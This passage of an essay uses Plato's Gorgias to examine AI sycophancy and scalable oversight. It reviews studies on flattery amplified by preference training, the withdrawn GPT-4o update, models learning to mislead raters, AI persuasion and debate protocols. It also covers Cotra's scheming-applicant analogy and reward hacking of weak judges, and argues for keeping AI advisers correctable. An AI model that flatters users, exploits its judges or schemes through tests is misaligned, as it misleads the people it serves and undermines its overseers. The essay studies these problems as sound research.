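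Training on human approval can turn raters' slight preference into a model's strong habit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives blunt and soothing answers equally often, and that raters prefer the soothing answer 55 times out of 100, which is odds of 55 to 45, or about 1.22. If the reward model has learnt this preference exactly, full training multiplies the model's own odds of soothing by 1.22 raised to some power. Engineers set that power when they decide how far the model may drift from where it started. With a power of 1, the model soothes people 55% of the time. With a power of 10 the figure is 88%, and with a power of 20 it is 98%, though no rater asked for a model that almost always soothes people. A jury vote can also magnify a small margin, as when a narrow majority was enough to convict Socrates.

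Raters are more like the boys who choose between the cook and the doctor (464d) than like the jury at the doctor's trial. They compare pieces of advice and usually don't see what happens to anyone who follows it, so they can miss the harm a pleasant answer does a month later.

But a company can give its raters the guidance and time that Athenian jurors lacked. It can hire doctors to rate medical answers, let them look things up, and give them written standards that put accuracy above pleasantness. None of the four steps requires ignorant raters. The worry is greater when a company also trains on the reactions of its users, who have no written standards and may be rating advice about their own lives.

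### Advice about quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a study in the journal *Science*, measured how often chatbots side with people who ask for advice. They tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on three collections of text:

- 3,027 general requests for advice, which people had also answered.
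- 2,000 posts from a forum on the website Reddit where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong.
- 6,560 statements about deceptive, illegal or otherwise harmful acts.

Another AI model counted how often the replies explicitly endorsed what the person had done or planned. Overall, the chatbots did so 49% more often than people did. For the general requests, the figure was 48%, against a human rate of 39%. The study's chart shows the 48% as a difference from the human rate, so it seems to mean 48 percentage points, which would put the chatbots' rate at about 87%. The chatbots sided with 51% of the forum posters whom the community had blamed and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts, which included copying a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work.

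The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, people imagined being the person the forum had found at fault in a quarrel, and read a reply that endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, people discussed a real quarrel from their own past with a chatbot set up to be flattering or critical. The table gives the estimated effect of the flattering replies, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

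| What people rated | Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like style (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, reply labelled human or AI (801 people) | Own quarrel, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of coming back for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

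People who had imagined a quarrel also wrote a message to the other person. About 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery. Participants often described the flattering chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so the chatbots, like the cook, got credit for knowledge as well as for being pleasant. A warm, human tone did not significantly change how far people thought they were in the right. Telling people that the reply came from an AI made them trust it less, but had no significant effect on this belief either.

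The experiments compared flattering replies with critical ones and left out neutral replies, because readers tended to take them as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from the critical replies making people doubt themselves. In the live chats nobody had established who was at fault, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. Most of the measures were taken just after a short exchange and recorded what people said they would do, not what they did.

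The preference for flattery was also fairly small, at about half a point to a point on the scale, and much milder than the uproar Socrates expects from the jury of children. But preference training can magnify a small preference, and users said they were more likely to return to the flattering chatbot. A company that simply gave users what they liked would therefore tend to make its chatbot worse at advising them.

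### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were then using, but went back to an earlier version within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the update as "overly flattering or agreeable" and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT supplied affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness to a user who had asked for them while pretending to have an eating disorder.

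According to OpenAI's second post, *expanding on sycophancy*, the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press after an answer. It had also made other changes, including some to memory. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they might have tipped the model into sycophancy. A passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* says the changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". If so, a reward signal can restrain flattery as well as encourage it, depending on what goes into it.

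OpenAI also had something like the doctor's opinion before the launch. Willison (2025) quotes its description of "vibe checks", in which experts inside the company spend time with each new model to catch problems that automatic tests miss. Some testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but trials with a small number of users had gone well, and the company launched the update. It favoured the users' response over the experts' concerns, much as Gorgias said an assembly would choose an orator over a doctor (456b–c).

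Users were soon complaining about the flattery. This doesn't necessarily contradict their earlier approval, since a person may enjoy each compliment and still get tired of a week of them, and a button under a single answer records only the enjoyment. Users noticed this flattery because it was so heavy, but the participants in the *Science* study who called a flattering chatbot objective had not noticed that it was flattering them.

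OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which should help against flattery that people tire of. It would help less where the harm comes late, as it did for the customers of Mithaikos (518c–d).

### Are the raters to blame?

An early experiment found that training a model on people's approval could make it more convincing without making it more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's work was correct. The model had either answered questions about a long text or written computer programs. After the training, the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24% on the reading questions and 18% on the programs. Wen and colleagues called this effect unintended "sophistry".

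Other researchers later examined the code and reported serious bugs in the training. When they corrected one of the experiments, they didn't find the effect. The result is therefore weak evidence about preference training in general, though it is still plausible that people with three minutes to check a long answer will miss mistakes. Socrates similarly says that an orator can't teach a large court about important matters in a short time (455a).

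Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for a taste for flattery in the raters' choices themselves. The researchers, mostly at Meta, point out that agreeing with someone isn't sycophantic if the person is right. They therefore used an AI judge to record both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They applied it to three public collections of human choices, and compared the answer that people preferred with the one they rejected:

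| Collection | Who chose | Preferred answer agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers, choosing as if they had asked the question | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public comparing chatbots | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries, in a study of differing values | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak, and that much of it appears where the user was right. This suggests that raters are not like children who always choose sweets. But even a weak preference matters in training. Excluding ties, people in the first two collections chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time, compared with 55% in the invented example above. The researchers didn't train a model on these choices, so they can't say how much training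 would magnify the preference.

The collections differ most on the kind of question used in the *Science* study. When a user made a mistaken claim about morals or a personal relationship, voters on Chatbot Arena still favoured the more agreeable answer, by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, voters leaned slightly against it, by 2.3 points. The people, the questions and the instructions all differed, so it is hard to say which of them mattered, but raters' verdicts clearly depend on how the vote was set up.

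Written standards don't automatically reduce flattery. In many companies, an AI judge with written instructions now does some of the rating. To test such instructions, Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 attractive values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to encourage flattery, and had an AI model write marking instructions for each. Under the instructions for social harmony, the judge was to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model under instructions that stressed each value, and again under instructions that stressed its opposite. On average, the model agreed when it shouldn't have 39.9% of the time when the instructions stressed the values and 36.9% when they stressed the opposites. The gap is small, even though the researchers had chosen the values to produce one.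 With 20 values picked at random, the gaps went in both directions.

They also gave 14 finished models 3,298 messages designed to invite undeserved agreement. The rate of such agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across the models. Adding a short profile of the user before the message raised the rate in every model, by about 7 percentage points on average. The average rate across the models was 34.2% when the message suggested that the user didn't want to hear disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. Callicles, who resented being refuted, would have got more flattery than someone who asked for criticism, even though he needed criticism more.

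### Is a chatbot an orator?

Some writers think language models are what Socrates was attacking. Hall (2023), in *Plato, Rhetorical Art, ChatGPT, and The Sophist in the Machine*, argues that ChatGPT flatters writers by catering to their wishes and letting them believe they are making the choices in their own writing. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, call a language model a sophist in the sense of the *Gorgias*, "producing conviction without knowledge". They extend this to the step-by-step reasoning that many models now write before they answer, which they regard as more of the same output rather than a check on it. Two of the four authors work for a company that sells the kind of computer memory the paper recommends as part of the remedy.

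Both texts say "sophist" where Socrates would say "orator", a confusion that he admits is common (465c).

There is a little evidence that models write more persuasively than they should. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 75 essays by experts, 75 by other people and 75 by language models. The models grouped things in threes nearly twice as often as the experts did, and used about twice as many phrases that sound hesitant but don't tell the reader what is uncertain. But an essay with these habits can still be correct, and some of the hesitation may have come from the models' instructions, which were to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and engage with uncertainty.

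Socrates charged that rhetoric aims at pleasure and that it can't give the causes of what it does. The first charge fits preference training only when raters reward pleasant answers, because the training aims at whatever they reward. If the raters are doctors who reward correct diagnoses, it aims at something much closer to health. Rhetoric as Gorgias defined it was neutral in the same way. The wide range among the 14 models suggests that companies have rewarded very different things, so it makes little sense to say that all chatbots are flatterers or that none are.

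The charge about causes looks weaker still, because a model can often explain its answers. Someone who asks a chatbot why a drug lowers blood pressure will usually get an account of what the drug does in the body, which is roughly what Socrates expected of a doctor (501a). Chuma and colleagues would reply that the explanation comes from the same process as the answer, so it may be another persuasive speech. This is a fair warning against using a model's explanation as evidence of how it reached its answer. But Socrates asked doctors to explain the patient and the treatment, not their own thinking, and a patient can check an explanation of the drug against a textbook, however the model produced it.

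Chuma and colleagues mention a case that counts against their view. In July 2026 somebody announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known open problem in algebra, found with the help of an AI model. A mathematician can confirm it with a short calculation, and anyone who does so has knowledge, not just conviction. They respond that such results are "rootless", because the people who obtain them often can't answer questions about them or teach them. That is a real loss, and Socrates would probably have criticized those people for it. But the objection is about what they have understood, and it doesn't make the model's result flattery.

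Advice about a quarrel can't be checked with a short calculation. If a user asks the chatbot to explain why he was right to leave his brother's wedding early, a flattering model will supply reasons he can't easily test. The charge that models produce conviction without knowledge is therefore strongest where the *Science* study found people most easily swayed.

### Does a flatterer need a motive?

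A different objection is that language models cannot be sycophants because they have no interests to serve. Germani and Spitale (2026) argue this in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, saying that the word has always described a person acting for a purpose. They prefer "complacent", because a complacent system simply fails to challenge the user. They worry that talk of sycophantic models draws blame away from the companies that decide what to reward. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, argue that the word implies an attempt to win people's approval, but find that none of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceived the behaviour. For tests that involve no human judges, they suggest the term "agreeableness bias".

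The point about blame is a good one, but "complacent" doesn't describe the worst cases well. OpenAI's account of the withdrawn update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, as quoted by lennxa, includes "fueling anger" and "urging impulsive actions", which go beyond letting a mistake pass. Germani and Spitale also report that OpenAI's statement showed human raters rewarding cheerful answers. OpenAI made a narrower claim in its posts, blaming short-term feedback, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down.

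Socrates's word for flattery may fit better than the English one. He defines it as serving someone's pleasure without regard for what is better or worse (501c). An adviser can lack that regard without wanting anything in return. A chatbot's tendency to serve pleasure would have to come from its training. But Socrates also describes flattery as an impostor who baits fools (464d), and if that is essential to the idea, Germani and Spitale's objection applies to his word too.

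In Athens, a sycophant was a malicious prosecutor, and the word came to mean a flatterer only much later. The Greek *sykophantēs* literally means "one who shows the fig", and a popular story traces it to informers who denounced people for exporting figs illegally. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) note in *FIGS* that nobody can substantiate the story. The cook who prosecutes the doctor has flattered the children for years, so he is a sycophant in the modern sense. He would also be one in the Athenian sense if he knew that his charge was unfair.

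### What has made models flatter less

OpenAI's rollback removed the flattery that its update had added, but the problem went beyond that update. In the tests published in *Science*, 11 models from several companies, including GPT-4o, sided on average with about half of the people whom the forum had blamed.

A neutral tone and a label saying that the reply came from an AI barely changed the effect on people's judgment. Pulipaka and colleagues report that a model trained on carefully filtered data can still be sycophantic, and that no fix at the training stage is yet established. In the marking experiment, instructions that stressed the opposite of values such as supportiveness reduced undeserved agreement by only about one percentage point compared with neutral instructions.

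What a model knows about the user seems to matter more. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a profile raised the rate by about 2.4 percentage points, instead of 7, when a long, unrelated conversation about science and mathematics came between it and the question. They suggest that chatbots with a memory of their users might summarise profiles differently, or leave them out when a question calls for correction. But this would also have a drawback, because a doctor who knows nothing about his patient gives worse advice.

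Pulipaka and colleagues found that AI models under pressure to agree tended either to give way or, when told to prioritise accuracy, to become dismissive. They tested eight widely used models on 500 situations, in each of which an AI played a user who kept pressing for agreement over five messages and five replies. They scored each conversation for sycophancy and, separately, for whether the model acknowledged what the user had said about his feelings and circumstances.

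One of their examples is a user who insists that the earth is flat and says his friends have just humiliated him for it. A model that agrees with him to make him feel better is a flatterer, but one that lectures him on physics and ignores the humiliation is also a poor adviser, even though it keeps to the facts. The doctor in the *Gorgias* has the same fault. He can truthfully tell the children, "All this I did, my boys, for your health" (522a), but he doesn't mention that it hurt.

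## What follows when overseers must judge an adviser more capable than themselves?

An overseer who can't observe whether advice does any good will reward advice that looks good, whether that overseer is a patient, a jury or a company that trains chatbots. This may not matter much when the adviser has ordinary ability, since most advice that looks good to a careful person is good. It matters more when the adviser is far more capable than the overseer. Suppose an overseer catches 95 out of every 100 wrong answers. An adviser who made honest mistakes at random would seldom get one past her. But an adviser who could predict which five she would miss could give her only those, and she would approve every one. Training a chatbot on people's preferences could have the same result without any plan to deceive her, because it strengthens whatever wins approval.

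### The child who must hire an adult

Cotra (2021), in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, puts a child in the overseer's place. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no adult he can trust. He must hire somebody to run the company, invest his money and make the decisions a parent would, such as where he lives and goes to school. He can interview applicants or give them a trial, but he can't see their résumés or speak to their former employers.

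Cotra sorts the applicants into Saints, who want to look after the child's long-term interests, Sycophants, who do whatever makes him happy for now or satisfies the letter of his instructions, and Schemers, who want the company for purposes of their own. The child has a few ways to test them:

- He can ask for their plans and choose the one that makes most sense to him. But he doesn't know which plans are good, so he may choose a Sycophant's terrible plan or believe a Schemer's lies.
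- He can show them how he would decide things and choose the adult who decides most like him. Then an adult will run the company as an eight-year-old would.
- He can let several of them run things for a while and keep whoever makes him happiest or richest. But Sycophants are good at exactly this, and Schemers will behave well until they have the job.

Cotra thinks that by the time the child grows up and sees his mistake, he may well be penniless and unable to undo it.

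The child stands for people who train a powerful AI model, and the hiring stands for the training. A model that understood it was in training might behave well so that its trainers would leave its goals alone. Cotra reports that optimists think the comparison treats models too much like people, because such models may have no long-term goals. They also think training is fairly likely to produce a model that is honest even where nobody can check it. The story can't settle this dispute, but it does show that all three kinds of applicant would behave well during a test.

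| | The doctor's trial (521e–522b) | The hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | A jury of children | One eight-year-old |
| What they decide | Whether to punish a man who has treated them | Whom to put in charge of them |
| What they go by | The pain and the treats they remember | Interviews and trial periods |
| Who flatters | The cook, who may be sincere | Sycophants |
| Who deceives on purpose | Perhaps nobody | Schemers |
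| The mistake | They convict a good adviser | They hire a bad one |
| The adviser's power afterwards | None | Control of the judge's whole life |

Plato's children and Cotra's young heir lack the same knowledge but make opposite mistakes. The children reject a doctor they should have trusted, which makes the jury's power look like the danger, while the heir trusts someone he should have rejected, so the danger seems to lie in the adviser's power. A reader who knew only one of the stories could easily draw the wrong general lesson.

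The child may learn very little from his tests even if Saints do slightly better on them. Suppose 10 of 100 applicants are Saints, and 9 of them pass, along with 72 of the other 90. An applicant who passes has an 11% chance of being a Saint, compared with 10% before the test.

### How persuasive AI advisers have become

Nobody in the dialogue tests Gorgias's boast about beating a doctor before an assembly (456b–c). Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested something close to it by comparing AI models with skilled human persuaders. They ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, people in an online survey rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes,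 and participants were not told whether the persuader was a person or an AI. For comparison, some people chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points more than the neutral chat did. Every group of human persuaders moved it less:

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
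| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The lead over the coached debaters comes from a comparison within one experiment, so that row doesn't add up to the same total. The elite debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time, and could win up to £1,000. Coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. It made them slightly more persuasive, but not by enough to rule out chance.

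In the last experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues traced the AI's advantage to the length and speed of its replies, whereas Socrates would have expected it to win by giving pleasure. The AI wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the elite debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters vanished. An Athenian water-clock would not have helped much, because it gave both speakers equal time without limiting how many words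 they could fit into it.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that people could hardly tell when a persuader was wrong. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no connection with whether people thought their partner had made things up. People felt equally well informed by accurate and inaccurate claims, so they couldn't feel the difference between being convinced and being taught (454e).

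The results don't show that AI can persuade anyone of anything. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the human persuaders' effect was by then undetectable. All the conversations were in writing and between strangers, and the participants were people who take paid surveys. A doctor whose patients have known him for years might do better against the AI than a canvasser they have never met. The topics were policy questions, on which people may reasonably disagree, so a changed opinion wasn't necessarily a mistake. But an overseer who decides whether to trust an AI adviser by talking with it may be dealing with a better persuader than any human expert.

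### Making the advisers argue

If one persuasive adviser is dangerous, overseers could set a second one against it, as the doctor and the cook compete when each claims before the boys to understand food (464d). *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by such contests. Two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one said the most true and useful things. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

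"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two AIs debating where someone should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might have known nothing about passports at the start, but by the end he only has to decide a small question he understands.

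They also give a mathematical example. Suppose an AI claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a million, and the judge can't count them all. The AI must also state how many are in the lower half of the range. If its total is wrong, its figure for at least one half must be wrong, and its opponent says which. The AI and its opponent then split that half in the same way, and after about twenty splits they are arguing about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check. So a judge who can do only simple arithmetic can catch a false claim about a million numbers, if the opponent knows where the mistake is.

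The proposal by Irving and colleagues rests on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The cook's speech to the jury is a problem for this claim, because he doesn't need to lie about any event (521e–522a). The doctor would have to refute an omission, and he has only one sentence before the uproar. In a longer contest, he could try to reduce the dispute to something a child can see, by asking one of the jurors to show the court the leg that used to hurt. Irving and colleagues say that their claim has to be tested in any particular setting.

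Early tests were encouraging. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked people and AI models questions about science-fiction stories they hadn't read. Advisers who had read the stories argued for the right or the wrong answer:

| Help the judge received | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
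| One adviser, assigned the wrong answer half the time | 78% | 54% |
| Two advisers arguing for opposite answers | 88% | 76% |

AI judges became less accurate when researchers made a lone adviser better at winning approval. The judges became more accurate when two opposing advisers both became more persuasive, because the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more. If that held generally, overseers would have less to fear from persuasive AI when it argued in opposing pairs.

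However, the advisers could quote the story, and a program showed the judge which quotations were genuine. Athenian jurors had no such check on the laws that litigants quoted. A verified quotation could give the judges in this experiment part of the text they lacked, but one from a medical book can't make up for a child's ignorance of medicine.

### When a second adviser doesn't help

In later experiments, the judges had access to everything the advisers had but were less capable. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had a strong AI model answer programming and logic problems and a weaker one judge whether the answers were right. A copy of the strong model then acted as critic. This made the judges significantly more accurate in three of the five model pairs tested, mainly because they endorsed fewer wrong answers, but made no difference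 in the other two.

The researchers found two conditions that separated the successful pairs from the failed ones. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims. In one failed pair, when the judge heard only one adviser, it worked through the problem itself in at least 67% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed. When it also heard a critic, the share fell to at most 31%, and it began to summarise the two sides instead. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as the researchers admit, but the finding is plausible for human juries too, because jurors who only compare the speeches don't benefit from one that tells them where to look.

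Most of the judges in this research are AI models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also tested people, on little-known scientific and technical topics about which roughly half of them began with a false belief. Reading a debate raised the share who picked the right one of two statements from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is only a little better than chance. Questioning a single adviser made little difference, with 51.3% right before and 48.8% after. Voting in groups, with more weight for confident members, raised the share to 65.3%. Results for AI judges were mixed, and one model, Claude Sonnet 4, did slightly worse after debates.

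Debate between experts may be the wrong format for the weakest judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the advisers settled their differences step by step instead of attacking each other. The weakest AI judges did about 6% better with this method than with debate, while stronger judges did slightly worse. But a judge who relies on advisers to reach agreement needs them not to collude, and Cotra reports that pessimists expect Schemers to cooperate once they are collectively stronger than people.

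Advisers may also learn to exploit the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker AI judge approved its answers. With no critic, approval kept rising while the answers got worse. With a critic, the judge stayed about as reliable as before, and the model's best score was 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training against the known correct answers gave 77.3%. But in early trials without a limit on the critic's length, the critic quickly learned to win almost every time by writing a great deal, because the judge favoured long criticisms. As in the persuasion experiments, a cap removed the advantage gained from quantity. Here the cap was 150 words, and Kenton and colleagues note that it also stops a critic from explaining anything complicated.

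A dishonest debater can also use complexity to make an error hard to locate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes this problem, which Barnes and Christiano identified in 2020 in debates between people. The side with the wrong answer built long, intricate arguments that the honest side couldn't answer briefly. The honest side might know that the conclusion was false but be unable to point to the faulty step, a position close to the doctor's when he is at a loss (522b).

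According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the overseer of an AI system in use is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, with no opponent arguing against it. In the experiments with human judges, people judged less accurately this way than after a debate.

### Should the doctor be free of the jury?

One possible lesson of the trial is that children shouldn't judge doctors. The visitor in the *Statesman* took roughly this view when he allowed a skilled doctor to treat patients against their will. The equivalent for an AI adviser would be to let it act with no one able to correct it or switch it off.

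Whoever frees the adviser must first decide that it is a true doctor, which is the judgment the jury was unfit to make. The decision also depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose the jury will certainly dismiss whoever is on trial, which is the case that most favours freeing the adviser. Dismissal then does harm only if he is a true doctor, because the children lose their treatment, and freeing him does harm only if he is a false one, because they are stuck with him. Let *p* be the chance that he is a true doctor, and suppose that being stuck with a false one is *h* times as bad as losing a true one. Then freeing him is better only if *p* is greater than *h*/(1 + *h*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, a chance above 50% is enough. If being stuck with a false doctor is ten times as bad, the overseers need to be about 91% sure.

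After an applicant passes his tests, the child in Cotra's analogy is 11% sure that the applicant is a Saint. He should give up the power to dismiss this adult only if losing a Saint would be more than eight times as bad as being stuck with a Sycophant or a Schemer.

Trusting a false doctor usually seems a worse mistake than dismissing a true one. A jury can recall a doctor it has dismissed, but a false doctor whom nobody can dismiss will continue until he chooses to stop. This difference is hard to see in Plato's image because Socrates expects to be put to death (521d), which can't be reversed. The comparison could change in an emergency. If a plague were killing children daily and only the true doctor could cure it, dismissing him for even a week might be a disaster. But if juries made an exception for emergencies, a Schemer would have an obvious reason to claim falsely that there was one.

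An adviser's greater ability doesn't by itself strengthen the case for giving him freedom. A more capable doctor can do more good if he is genuine and more harm if he isn't, so restricting a genuine doctor and trusting a false one both become worse mistakes.

### Better evidence for the jury

A less drastic lesson is to keep the jury and improve the evidence it judges by. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, johnswentworth (2023) doubts that people can safely hand over work they don't understand, including research on how to make AI systems do what people intend. Some readers disagreed, pointing out that people hand over such work all the time. One of them, DirectedEvolution, argued that this works when a layman can see whether the whole project succeeded. Few people could have designed the Apollo 11 spacecraft, but everyone could see that the astronauts landed on the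 Moon and came home. Louis XV of France could offer plenty of money and status for a smallpox vaccine, but nobody then had a standard way to tell whether a medicine worked.

This seems right, and it suggests that outcomes help with a bridge or a computer program, where failure is soon obvious, but much less where success can be faked for a while. Cotra imagines an AI financial adviser that wins approval by making its customers money, and learns to put them into Ponzi schemes, frauds that pay early investors with later investors' money. The customers would be as pleased as the cook's were, until the scheme collapsed. Seeing a failure also doesn't show the overseer whom to hire instead. johnswentworth's uncle could see that the app built for his business was slow and buggy, but he couldn't tell which developers would have done better.

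*Rival experts* can help when outcomes come late. johnswentworth observes that placebos easily fool patients, while other doctors have at least some idea of what should work. The debate experiments suggest that a rival helps if he knows more than the judge and the judge checks what he points to. The gains for human judges have been modest when the debaters had no hidden text to quote.

Explanations help when the overseer can check the steps, as with the prime numbers. An explanation that only leaves him feeling better informed is worth very little, because false claims did this well in the persuasion experiments. It also helps to let the overseer decline to decide. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges gave probabilities, so a judge whom the debate had only confused could say so. The paper also suggests that, in the worst case, judges could decide only when one side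 had given positive proof. This would protect the children from the cook's argument, since he proves nothing about health, but it wouldn't get them treated, because the doctor hasn't proved anything either.

Better evidence takes time and money to gather, and some of it arrives too late to use. But it is worth having whoever the adviser turns out to be, because it helps the doctor and hurts the cook.

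### A doctor who accepts the verdict

The adviser could let the overseers dismiss or correct him even when he is sure that they are wrong, as Socrates accepted his sentence. He can do this without flattering them. A doctor who accepts the children's verdict stops treating the leg but keeps telling them that it needs treatment, whereas a flatterer would tell them that they were right to complain.

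The children are harmed whenever they overrule the doctor and he was right, and the harm may be large. Suppose that he and the jury disagree 100 times and he is right 90 times. If every mistake is equally bad and irreversible, the children would be better off if he ignored the jury, so a rule that he should always submit looks foolish from his side.

But the jury doesn't know that he is right 90 times in 100. If it did, it could simply take his advice, and he would have no need to override it. An adviser who resists only when he is sure he is right is no safer, because a sincere quack is sure as well. So the argument for submission holds even if the jury isn't wise, as long as the overseers don't yet know which kind of adviser they have and can correct most of their own mistakes later. As their evidence improves, they can overrule him less often, and less is lost by his submitting.

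Submission has two weaknesses that evidence can't fully remove. A Schemer could promise to submit and keep the promise until it mattered, so an adviser's obedience in small matters proves little about large ones. An adviser could also obey every verdict and still get its own way, if it could persuade the jury to reach any verdict it liked. The results on persuasion make this a practical worry about AI advisers. Overseers who want the final say need some evidence that the adviser didn't supply.

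### Who says that he is a doctor?

All three lessons depend on who is on trial. Freeing the adviser is excellent if he is the doctor and ruinous if he is a quack, while submission is a sad waste in the first case and a rescue in the second. Socrates can tell Callicles that the defendant is a doctor because he made him up (521e). Anyone who calls an AI adviser the doctor and its overseers the children assumes what the overseers are trying to determine, and the company that sells the adviser has a motive to assume it.

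Human doctors can examine one another, but an adviser more capable than every human would have no peers except other AI systems. If AI systems have to vouch for one another, it matters a good deal whether they are all copies of one model. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate, and looked at the judges who were in the minority. When all seven were copies of one model, minority judges with the right answer gave it up 16.5% of the time, and those with the wrong answer corrected it only 8.6% of the time. When the panel mixed different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%.
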